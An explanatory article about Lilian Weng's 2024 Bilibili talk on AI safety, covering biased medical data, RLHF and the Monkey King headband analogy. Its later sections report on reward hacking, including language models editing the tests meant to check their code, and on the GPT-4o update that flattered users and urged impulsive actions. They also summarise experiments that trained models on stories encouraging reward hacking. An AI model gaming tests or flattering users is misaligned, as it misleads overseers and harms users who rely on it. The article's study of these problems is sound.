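# Lilian Weng's 2024 Bilibili talk on AI safety

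## The speaker, the event and the record of the talk

"AI Safety and the Way of 'Cultivation'" (AI安全与“培养”之道) is a talk that the AI researcher Lilian Weng (翁荔, Weng Li) gave in Chinese in autumn 2024 at the Super Science Evening (超级科学晚), a science event of the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Weng was then vice-president of research and safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She spoke to the general public about AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or unintended behaviour. Bilibili had broadcast the talk by 6 November 2024, the date of tech360.tv's *OpenAI Safety Executive Advocates for Responsible AI Development at Bilibili Event* (2024), a short news summary in English. The exact day and the length of the talk remain uncertain, as does whether Weng spoke live or on a recording.

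The English title comes from DataFunTalk's *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript*. The title's odd word, "cultivation", translates 培养 (péiyǎng), an everyday Chinese verb for bringing up a child or training a junior colleague. The title therefore likens building an AI system to raising a child. The tech360.tv summary faintly echoes this image, saying that education, security and research help AI's "smoother growth process".

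### Weng's work up to the talk

Before joining OpenAI in 2018, Weng was a data scientist and software engineer at Facebook, Dropbox and the lending company Affirm, according to Rafieyan's Business Insider profile, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. She spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI on robotics. In *The power of continuous learning* (2022), an interview on OpenAI's own site, Weng describes teaching a single human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. They used no real-world training data and relied heavily on domain randomization, which means changing the properties of a simulated world, such as the cube's weight or slipperiness, from one trial to the next. A controller that copes with thousands of slightly different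 simulated cubes has a fair chance of coping with a real one. Weng therefore had years of practice with reinforcement learning before she used dog training to explain it to a Bilibili audience.

At the beginning of 2021 she took charge of OpenAI's Applied AI Research team and began working on the safety of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the interview she highlights several of the team's projects. The team built test data and tasks to measure how readily a model produces hateful, sexual or violent text. It drew up a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content and built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect such content and label what was wrong with it. It was also working on ways to make the model less likely to produce unsafe text. It designed a method for reducing social bias in the pictures made by DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, with people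 checking the results.

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, Weng built the company's Safety Systems team, which worked on safeguards for released models. She became a vice president in August 2024. By then, Rafieyan reports, she had also taken over the preparedness team after OpenAI reassigned its former leader, Aleksander Madry, in July. That team's task was to guard against major risks from the company's most advanced models. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, the policy behind this work, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, concentrated on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither English summary of the talk mentions weapons or autonomous models. The topics they do mention are much closer to Weng's work in 2021 and 2022 than to her preparedness role.

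Outside the company, Weng was best known for Lil'Log, a technical blog she began in 2017 as private study notes. She was reading too many papers to keep in order, and she believed the best test of having learned something is whether you can teach it correctly and clearly. The blog's readers were people who work in machine learning, but a speaker at a popular science evening cannot assume that anyone in the audience has read a paper.

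Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, days after the talk, and later co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She left that company in July 2026, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

### Bilibili and a company absent from China

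Bilibili is a Shanghai video platform that started in 2009 and had about 500 million users in early 2026. Viewers' comments run across the picture while a video plays, and most of what people watch there is entertainment. It is an unusual place for a senior figure from an American AI laboratory to speak, especially one from OpenAI, which did not offer its services in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. In July 2024, according to tech360.tv, the company also restricted Chinese users' access to its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to OpenAI's models and receive answers. The restriction affected developers who were building products on those models.

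About four months later, Weng, an OpenAI vice-president, explained AI safety to people whom OpenAI did not accept as customers. A listener who wanted to try her advice on writing prompts (the instructions a user types to a model) would most likely have used a Chinese chatbot. That hardly weakens the advice, because Chinese and American chatbots work on the same principle.

The audience had closer ties to American AI research than the company's absence would suggest. tech360.tv cites figures from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI researchers come from and work. In 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions were originally from China, up from 27% in 2019. OpenAI doesn't publish a similar breakdown of its staff.

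### Language models, alignment and AI safety

Following the talk requires some idea of what a language model does. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains that the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time.

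For example, after "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.4 and "sofa" 0.2, with the remaining 0.4 spread over everything else. If it then gives a full stop after "mat" a probability of 0.5, the probability of the ending "mat." is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The probability of a longer passage is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the token that came next in existing text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. Modern models have billions or even trillions of these numbers.

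Nothing in this procedure separates good advice from bad. The model gets better at continuing text the way people have written it, and people have written insults, errors and dangerous suggestions, among other things. Suppose someone types "How do I get rid of a wasps' nest?" A model with only this training may continue with a sensible answer. It may equally continue with a second question, as on a forum page where several people have the same problem, or with a recommendation to use petrol and a match. The person wanted only the sensible answer, but all three are plausible continuations of the text.

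Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with human values. These two aims can conflict. A model that writes a convincing fake bank letter for a swindler does what its user intends but violates values that nearly everyone else holds. In the 2022 OpenAI interview, Weng gives a practical reason for each aim. She argues that an extremely powerful system will not create as much value as people need if they cannot communicate their goals to it, and that a misaligned model is a safety concern because it has not learned what to avoid.

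AI safety is a broader term than alignment, and the Applied AI team's projects illustrate the difference. A classifier that catches a violent passage before it reaches a reader prevents harm without changing the model that wrote the passage, so it is a safety measure but not alignment. Training the model to be less likely to write such a passage is alignment, and it also contributes to safety.

Weng did not separate alignment from safety so sharply. In the interview she calls them the most urgent challenges in AI and adds that to some extent they "may be the same issue about controllability or steerability". Many harms do come from systems that people cannot steer well enough, but not all do. The model that writes the swindler's letter is, if anything, too easy to steer, and tech360.tv lists malicious exploitation among the dangers that Weng raised on Bilibili. The distinction matters here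 because the talk has "safety" in its title, while the main technique it explains, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is an alignment method. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and their comparisons supply the reward used in training.

### What the summaries can and cannot establish

DataFunTalk, a Chinese outlet that covers data and AI technology, published a full Chinese transcript of the talk in November 2024, the day after Weng announced her resignation. The only evidence in English of what she said is two short, second-hand summaries.

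The first is an English condensation of the DataFunTalk article on the website BestHub. It reduces the talk to a handful of sentences, but it is based on an article that contained the transcript and keeps a number of concrete details. The second is the tech360.tv piece, which names the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper, as its source. It is therefore a summary of a news report of a talk in another language, and the site says it presents its news stories with the help of AI. One sentence, about OpenAI's absence from China, was plainly garbled in the condensing and puts the company itself "in a select group of countries subject to US sanctions". The newspaper presumably wrote that the decision put China in such a group.

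Translation has also affected the wording of the summaries. Tech360.tv has Weng recommending "AI security" alongside alignment research, but she may have said AI safety, because the Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both. The DataFunTalk summary mentions a "tightening rope" on Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, who wears a tightening headband in the novel *Journey to the West*. Apart from the title, the two summaries put only that phrase and "double-edged sword", tech360.tv's description of AI, in quotation marks as if from the talk. Neither phrase is safe to treat as Weng's exact wording.

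The broad themes are better supported, because the two English summaries agree on a good deal. One came through a newspaper report published before the resignation, and the other through a transcript printed after it. In both, Weng warns about bias in data, calls for diverse, high-quality training data, and insists that people outside research laboratories have a part to play. Most of the colourful details, including the dog and the Monkey King, appear only in the DataFunTalk summary. They are probably genuine, since whoever condensed the transcript had little reason to invent them, and a reporter with only a few paragraphs had good reason to leave them out.

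The two texts are too short to show what Weng left out of the talk. If neither mentions a caveat about human feedback, a figure or the name of a medical study, she may still have given it. But her expertise alone is not enough reason to assume that she made a careful qualification the texts don't record.

### The order of the talk

Only the DataFunTalk summary gives a rough sequence. If it follows the order of the talk, Weng began by telling the audience that they share responsibility for AI safety with researchers, and described what safe AI could do for them in daily life, such as intelligent home systems and health assistants. She then discussed the need to build AI on sound safety foundations and the data that models learn from. Her example of what can go wrong with that data was medical datasets with a gender bias.

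Weng next discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback. She explained reinforcement learning through the training of a dog, then described how people's rankings of answers can guide a large language model towards better and safer behaviour. The summary then covers her practical tips on prompting, chiefly to supply detailed context and choose keywords carefully, and the comparison between alignment and the Monkey King's headband. These are introduced with "also", so they may have come elsewhere in the talk. It is also unclear where the "double-edged sword" came in the talk, though a phrase like that would suit an opening. The article ends with an appeal to Bilibili's active users to take part in the safety, supervision and alignment of AI, but it is unclear whether Weng ended her talk this way or the outlet added the appeal.

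## Risks, biased data and what the audience was asked to do

Together, the two English summaries outline Weng's argument. She said that AI can help people a lot in everyday life but can also hurt them, and that much depends on how carefully its makers train it, which requires good data. Because AI affects everybody, she argued, researchers should not be the only people who look after its safety.

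### The two edges of the sword

tech360.tv reports that Weng called AI a "double-edged sword". For the good edge, DataFunTalk gives two of her examples, intelligent home systems and health assistants. They are modest ones. In the 2022 interview with OpenAI, Weng looked forward to artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and hoped it would take over repetitive tasks and speed up scientific discovery. Someone watching Bilibili at home can picture a clever heating system more easily than that.

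The examples also help to explain why she made safety the foundation for these benefits, though neither summary gives her reasoning. The people who rely most on such products could be harmed most by a fault. A home system saves its owner work only if it can act unsupervised, so the owner has to give it control of the heating, the cameras and perhaps the front-door lock. A health assistant is most useful to people who cannot check its advice.

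The tech360.tv summary names data bias and malicious exploitation as risks of AI. Bias can harm patients even when everyone involved means well, whereas misuse requires someone who intends harm, such as a swindler who asks a model for a fake bank letter. Neither summary gives an example of misuse, and "malicious exploitation" could cover attacks on an AI system as well as attacks that use one.

The double-edged sword is a better image for misuse than for bias. A model that writes clearer letters for a bank also writes more convincing forgeries, so developers cannot easily improve the useful ability without improving the harmful one. By contrast, a diagnostic model that misses disease in women is just a worse model, and nobody gains from the fault. Weng's remedy of diverse, high-quality data can reduce bias but does little to stop fraud. To limit misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful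 requests, run classifiers on users' prompts and models' answers, and close abusers' accounts. Some of this work falls under the security and alignment research that, according to tech360.tv, Weng also called for.

Neither summary mentions loss of human control over AI, the danger that worries many safety researchers most, but that is weak evidence about the talk. The Monkey King's headband restrains someone much stronger than his master, so it could easily have led Weng to the subject.

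### How skewed data does harm

Data bias is a systematic skew in training data that makes a model less accurate or less fair for some people. Weng gave the example of gender-biased medical data, but neither summary includes a specific dataset or disease, so an invented case is needed to show how the harm occurs.

A hospital wants a model that detects a disease from scans, and most of the scans in its archive come from men. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors over the whole archive, so the model mainly learns what the disease looks like in men. If the disease looks different in women, the model has few examples to learn that from.

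Suppose the model detects the disease in 90% of ill men but only 60% of ill women. The hospital tests it on patients from the same archive, 90% of them men and 10% women. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87%. On an even mix of men and women, the model would detect only 75% of cases.

| Ill patients | Men detected | Women detected | Overall detection rate |
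|---|---|---|---|
| 900 men, 100 women | 810 | 60 | 87% |
| 500 men, 500 women | 450 | 300 | 75% |

In the even mix, the model misses 250 people, 200 of them women. The hospital could not have predicted this from the 87% figure.

The skew in the training data therefore creates the gap between men and women, and the same skew in the test data hides it. If developers alter the model so that it detects 92% of ill men and 50% of ill women, the overall rate on the skewed test rises to 87.8%. A team that keeps whichever version has the best overall score would keep the one that is worse for women.

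An easy protection is to calculate the detection rate separately for each group. *CheXclusion* (2021), a study of X-ray classifiers trained on prominent public datasets, measures the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of ill patients whose disease the model detects. In the invented case, that difference is 30 percentage points.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

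Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, measured the effect of skewed training data. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They trained neural networks on sets of images that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female, and tested each network on men and women separately. The men's and women's sets contained the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in disease frequency could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the images.

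Their measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. For a single disease, this is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Networks trained only on X-rays of men did consistently worse on women, and vice versa. The pattern held for two other network designs and for a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

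The most encouraging result is that the system worked about as well for men when trained on a balanced set as on an all-male one, with no loss the researchers could detect. The two sets were the same size, so the balanced one had only half as many images of men. For this kind of system, then, Weng's advice to use diverse data has good experimental support, and following it does not mean harming one group's health to improve another's.

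The study doesn't settle whether the two original collections were unbalanced enough to do harm. They were 43.5% and 40% female before the researchers skewed them on purpose, and the experiment tested no proportion of female patients between 25% and 50%. Nobody could check many other collections for imbalance, because most public medical image datasets at the time did not record patients' sex.

Equal AUCs also don't guarantee equal care, because a hospital has to choose a cut-off score above which it treats a patient as probably ill. A model might rank ill women above healthy women as reliably as it ranks ill men above healthy men, while giving all women somewhat lower scores. Its AUC would be the same for both sexes, but a single cut-off would miss more ill women.

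These networks analyze images, whereas a health assistant built on a language model learns from text. Imbalance is much harder to count in text, because an article can be about women and still describe their symptoms badly.

### When the labels are biased too

Balancing the numbers of men and women in a dataset does not correct errors in its labels. In the main X-ray collection, the labels came from a program that analysed radiologists' reports. Suppose a similar collection has 1,000 ill men and 1,000 ill women, and the radiologists noticed the disease in 900 of the men but only 700 of the women. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will miss 100 ill men and 300 ill women. It will still get a perfect test score for both sexes, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Correcting this would require better labels, for instance from biopsies or a second reading by specialists,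 rather than more X-rays of women.

The labels used for language models are often people's opinions of an answer, and no objective test can settle whether a chatbot's reply was offensive. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that raters from different regions and annotation platforms differed significantly in how they judged the safety of conversations with a chatbot. If a company hires all its raters in one place, its labels will reflect how people there judge safety.

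Raters also differ in habits that have little to do with their values. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, discuss severity, a tendency to give harsher marks than other raters would, and centrality, a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. They propose to correct for such habits with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In its simplest form, for ratings that are either good or bad, the idea is

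log-odds of a good rating = quality of the answer − severity of the rater

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating divided by the chance of a bad one. Take an answer of quality 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2, which is an 88% chance of rating it good. A strict rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. If the raters' sets of answers overlap enough, a program can estimate quality and severity separately. It cannot find a prejudice that all the raters share, because it can only measure severity against the other raters.

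Weng had already written about data quality in *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data* (2024), posted on Lil'Log nine months before the talk. She calls high-quality data the fuel for training deep learning models. She writes that machine-learning techniques can help with quality, but that collecting data from people fundamentally takes attention to detail and careful execution. She also quotes a complaint by other researchers: "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work".

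According to *思考高质量人类数据*, a Chinese digest of a Lil'Log post, the post divides the work of producing high-quality human data into designing the task, choosing and training the raters, and collecting and combining their answers. Raters also need clear guidelines and regular calibration. The post also describes a 1907 experiment in which a crowd's combined guess of an ox's weight was very accurate.

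Averaging many people's guesses, as in the ox example, reduces random error but not an error they all share. Suppose that 100 people guess, and that each is typically wrong by 50 kg in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by about 5 kg, which is 50 divided by the square root of 100. If a shared misconception also makes everyone guess 30 kg too low, the average will be about 30 kg too low however many people guess. To reduce a shared error, a developer needs different raters, or better instructions for the ones it has.

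Often there are too few raters even for the first purpose. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, most researchers use one to five raters per item, which is often too few to capture natural disagreement. If one person in ten would find an answer offensive, there is a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen raters will (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a majority of the three would flag it in fewer than 3% of cases. With 20 raters, the chance of including no one who objects falls to 12%, but a majority vote would still almost always overrule those who do. A developer who wants to know about a minority's objection has to keep the individual ratings and look at them.

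The post treats data quality as a long series of practical decisions about people. The English summaries of the talk address it only with the adjectives "diverse" and "high-quality", plus "robust" in tech360.tv's version.

### What a user can change

Weng's advice to give detailed context and choose keywords carefully when prompting is sound. Because a language model continues the text in front of it, every useful detail in a prompt changes which answers are probable. If the user who asks about the wasps' nest adds that it is in the attic and that a child in the house is allergic to stings, the model is much more likely to recommend calling a pest controller. Keywords have a similar effect. A question about "myocardial infarction" resembles medical writing and tends to get a more clinical answer than one about a "heart attack".

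A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, so the next user starts with the same model. Only the developer can change the training data, the labels, the filters around the model or the tests it must pass before release.

A user can sometimes make up for a gap in the training data. A woman who worries about her heart can state her sex, age and symptoms, and paste in a page of medical guidance on heart disease in women. The model can then use information it had not learned well. But she has to suspect the gap first, and a confident answer gives her little reason to. A patient whose X-ray goes through a classifier has no prompt to improve. Neither summary presents prompting as a cure for bias, and it would rarely fix the bias in Weng's own medical example.

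In DataFunTalk's summary, Weng appeals to the public to help supervise AI. The wording may not be hers, but tech360.tv also reports that she asked for human involvement and collaboration. Neither summary includes a concrete task for the audience. Supervising a model from outside is hard because bias shows up when someone compares many cases, and most users see only their own. A woman whose disease a model misses, for example, gets a reassuring result that looks just like a correct one.

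Users can check a chatbot for bias by asking it the same health question twice and changing only "man" to "woman". Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the two answers will often differ anyway, and it takes many repetitions before a difference means much. Reports from thousands of users are more informative, if the developer collects and acts on them. The public can therefore help find faults, and people from a badly served group may be the first to notice one, but the company is still responsible for fixing them. People can influence a model more directly if a developer asks them to compare its answers and uses their choices in training.

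## Human feedback and the talk's analogies for training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices in training. It is the only training method that DataFunTalk's summary reports Weng explaining. She used the comparison to dog training to introduce people's rankings of answers. The summary gives no further detail about the dog, but presumably it got a treat for obeying, since the comparison would make little sense without a reward.

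Much of the work in RLHF goes into producing a usable reward, because judging whether a chatbot is helpful and harmless is harder than seeing whether a dog in training has sat down.

### From rankings to a reward

Early language models wrote impressive text but needed heavy extra training on each task to pursue a user's particular goal, as Po (2026) explains in the lecture *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

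Comparing answers is easier for people than writing them. National Taiwan University's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a set of lecture slides in Chinese, illustrates this with a question about Taiwan's highest mountain. For supervised fine-tuning, someone has to write the answer, "Yushan". For RLHF, the model produces two answers, "Yushan" and "Does anyone know?", and a person only has to pick the better one. The difference in effort is trivial in this example, but many people who could not write a good condolence letter can tell which of two is better.

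RLHF usually starts with a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons.

No company could hire enough people to judge every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. The following formula connects its scores to the raters' choices:

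P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 82%.

The loss measures how far this prediction was from the rater's actual choice. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss, and choices that the model gave a low probability have a larger effect. In this example, a vote for B pushes the two scores together about 4.5 times as strongly as a vote for A pushes them apart.

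Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so a score of 2.0 doesn't mean an answer is good. The difference also doesn't measure how much better one answer is. Suppose 82 out of 100 raters prefer a cheerful reply about a headache to a dull one that tells the patient to see a doctor tonight. The score that best fits these votes is 1.5 higher for the cheerful reply, even if following it harms the patient.

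In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

where the two probabilities are those that the new and original models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. If the language model starts to write very different text, the scores may mean little.

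The value of β also affects how much of the raters' disagreement remains in the new model's output. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and training finds the best balance between reward and penalty. The odds that the new model writes A rather than B are then e^(1.5/β) to 1.

| β | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.1 | more than 3 million to 1 |

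With β at 1, the model writes A 82% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it almost never writes B, although nearly a fifth of the raters preferred it. The finished chatbot's answers can therefore fail to reflect a minority's preference even when the reward model captures it accurately.

OpenAI had used the method well before Weng's talk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to produce InstructGPT. The training used prompts that people had submitted to earlier versions of InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, and found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. This is strong evidence that feedback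 can make a model more useful. But people's preferences were both the source of the reward and the main test of success, so raters could miss the same mistakes in testing that they had overlooked in training.

An autumn 2025 lecture at UC San Diego listed RLHF as one of four popular approaches to alignment, along with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from AI feedback and direct preference optimization. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons. Direct preference optimization also uses comparisons, but without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly with the formula above, replacing the score with β × ln(new probability / original probability). Weng's description of rankings guiding a model fits this newer method nearly as well as it fits RLHF.

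### What the dog gets right

The dog is a natural analogy because the term "reinforcement" comes from psychology. The University of Houston radio episode *Reinforcement Learning* describes the process as trying, failing and adjusting. Just as a dog can learn to sit without understanding an explanation, a rater can guide a model without being able to explain why one answer is better.

Rewards are harder to time well for a model than for a dog. The first reinforcement learning algorithms tried random actions and got a reward only when they succeeded, so it was hard to tell which action had helped. A dog trainer avoids much of this problem by giving the treat immediately. In RLHF, a single score typically covers a whole answer, which may be hundreds of words long. If one sentence spoiled the answer, the score alone doesn't show which one, so training has to find the pattern across many answers.

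Trainers can also reward progress. Suppose the owner wants the dog to go to its basket and gives it a biscuit for every step in that direction. A clever dog may learn to step forward, back and forward again, collecting biscuits indefinitely. A Lil'Log post by Weng discusses a mathematical remedy, potential-based reward shaping. In its simplest form, the extra reward for a move is

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

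where Φ is higher nearer the basket. A step back now costs as much as a step forward earns, so a dog that ends where it started gains nothing. The extra reward for a whole walk depends only on where it starts and ends, and the best way to earn the main reward stays the same.

The dog-training analogy is misleading about what a reward is. A dog enjoys its biscuit and may expect another tomorrow. For a language model, a reward is a number that determines how a program adjusts the model during training, and a chatbot in ordinary use need not receive any reward. Behaving in a way that once received high scores doesn't show that a model wants a high score now.

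### Pleasing the trainer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, if an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each piece of litter it brings in from the garden, the dog may start pulling litter out of the bin, which earns biscuits but leaves the garden no cleaner. Weng wrote about reward hacking in her Lil'Log post of 28 November 2024, about three weeks after the talk.

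In the post, Weng explains that reward hacking exists because training environments are often imperfect and rewards are fundamentally hard to specify accurately. In her examples, some language models learned to change the tests meant to check their code, and others gave answers that mimicked a user's preferences. She considers such behaviour "pretty concerning" and probably one of the major obstacles to using AI models more autonomously. According to a Chinese digest of the post, existing research was mostly theoretical and practical remedies were lacking.

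Neither English summary of the talk mentions reward hacking, so Weng may have left it out. She was about to cover the problem at length for specialists, and she could have used the dog example to explain it without mathematics.

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a blunter criticism, calling the reward model "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters seem to like, whether or not they solve the problem. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for very long before the language model learns to exploit the reward model. Summarizing an article has no objective reward comparable to winning a game.

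Weng's coding example shows that a model can cheat even on an objective test. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on a rater's impression, but a model that can edit the tests can pass them without fixing the program. More capable models also have more ways to cheat. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, argues that many of the hacks it describes would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. The post also warns that models may learn to cheat in training and keep cheating on new tasks after release.

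### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

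OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. If they make up 50% and both sets of scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

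The checks before release failed in a similar way. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But a test of whether users like a model is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to be liked, just as the hospital's mostly male test set hid its model's failures in women. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that "the wrong call".

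This is good evidence that rewarding approval can go wrong on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including adding fresher data and using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and its account doesn't include measurements of each change's effect. The company did not dismiss user feedback, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

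### The Monkey King's headband

DataFunTalk's summary does not record what Weng meant by comparing alignment to Sun Wukong's headband. Readers can draw several lessons from the headband's role in *Journey to the West*, but Weng may not have intended them.

In *Journey to the West*, Wukong, a monkey strong enough to have fought the armies of heaven, escorts the monk Tang Sanzang to India to collect Buddhist scriptures. The monk tricks him into putting on a magic headband, which the monk can tighten painfully by reciting a spell. This lets a weak overseer control a much stronger companion, which is what many people hope AI safety will achieve.

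The headband is a rather poor analogy for RLHF, however. The spell gives Wukong a reason to hold back but leaves his temper and opinions unchanged. RLHF changes what the model tends to write, and its raters need not be present when someone uses the finished chatbot. The headband is more like the controls that a company applies to a model after training. OpenAI used one during the GPT-4o episode when, late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's text. This quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday the company started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

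The novel also shows how such a control can fail. In one famous episode, the White Bone Demon approaches the travellers disguised as a young woman, then as her elderly mother and finally as her elderly father. Wukong sees through each disguise and strikes, but the monk is fooled and believes that Wukong is murdering innocent people. He recites the spell to punish Wukong and eventually sends him away. The headband works throughout, but it punishes Wukong for doing the right thing because the monk who controls it has been deceived.

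Raters can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a long contract, and the more confident one misses a clause that could ruin the client. If 70% of raters prefer the confident summary because they don't have time to read the contract, the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 higher. Training then penalizes the correct summary. Hiring more raters won't fix this if they are equally rushed.

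Researchers call supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check *scalable oversight*. One approach is to give the rater an AI assistant that points out possible errors, such as the missing clause. The rater then has to decide whether to trust the assistant. The monk had to make a similar decision about another of his companions, the pig Zhu Bajie. When the dead demon turned into a skeleton, Zhu Bajie persuaded him that Wukong had conjured it up to escape punishment.

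### Raising a model

At the end of the novel, Wukong becomes a Buddha and asks the monk to remove the headband, but it is already gone. He has changed enough not to need it. The word "cultivation" (培养) in the talk's title suggests a similar hope for AI, that a model with good values would behave well even with nobody there to restrain it.

Neither English summary records how Weng developed this image, and in tech360.tv's version, the education she recommends could mean educating AI or educating people. The comparison with a pupil is familiar. The slides from National Taiwan University, for example, describe a model's first training on text as self-study, supervised fine-tuning as guidance from a master, and RLHF as practice in real combat.

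Parents cannot rehearse every situation their child will meet, so they explain their reasons and hope the child will apply them elsewhere. Stories partly serve the same purpose. A developer can try a similar approach with a model by training it on documents that describe good and bad behaviour, rather than by rewarding its answers.

A model can pick up bad lessons from such reading as well as good ones. Anthropic researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of fictional documents about reward hacking, one encouraging it and the other discouraging it. They trained models on the documents and measured how often the models cheated. Reward hacking rose or fell after this training, and the change often persisted through further training. A developer that wants to bring up a model well therefore has to pay attention to what the model reads as well as what it is rewarded for.

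Unlike a parent, a developer can train several versions of the same model, test them all and discard the worst, or return to an earlier version if a new one turns out badly. But a developer has much less reason to assume that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

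Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in an update on his team's priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments. Their results are consistent with his remark, since training on cases close to the test produced the same narrowness. They found that training on advice, stories and explanations can carry over further, but their most striking figure comes from a single test of older models. Developers will also need some version of the headband until they can show that a model's values hold in situations very unlike its training.

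## What the talk said about OpenAI, and how it was received

Weng spoke on Bilibili as an OpenAI vice-president, but tech360.tv reports that she avoided discussing OpenAI or the US-China technology rivalry and kept to the fundamentals of AI development.

DataFunTalk's summary supports this. It mentions no OpenAI product, policy or internal procedure, and RLHF is the only topic in it closely connected to the company. The article went on to discuss OpenAI's troubles, so its author had good reason to keep any substantial remark by Weng about the company. The summary could still have left out a passing mention of ChatGPT.

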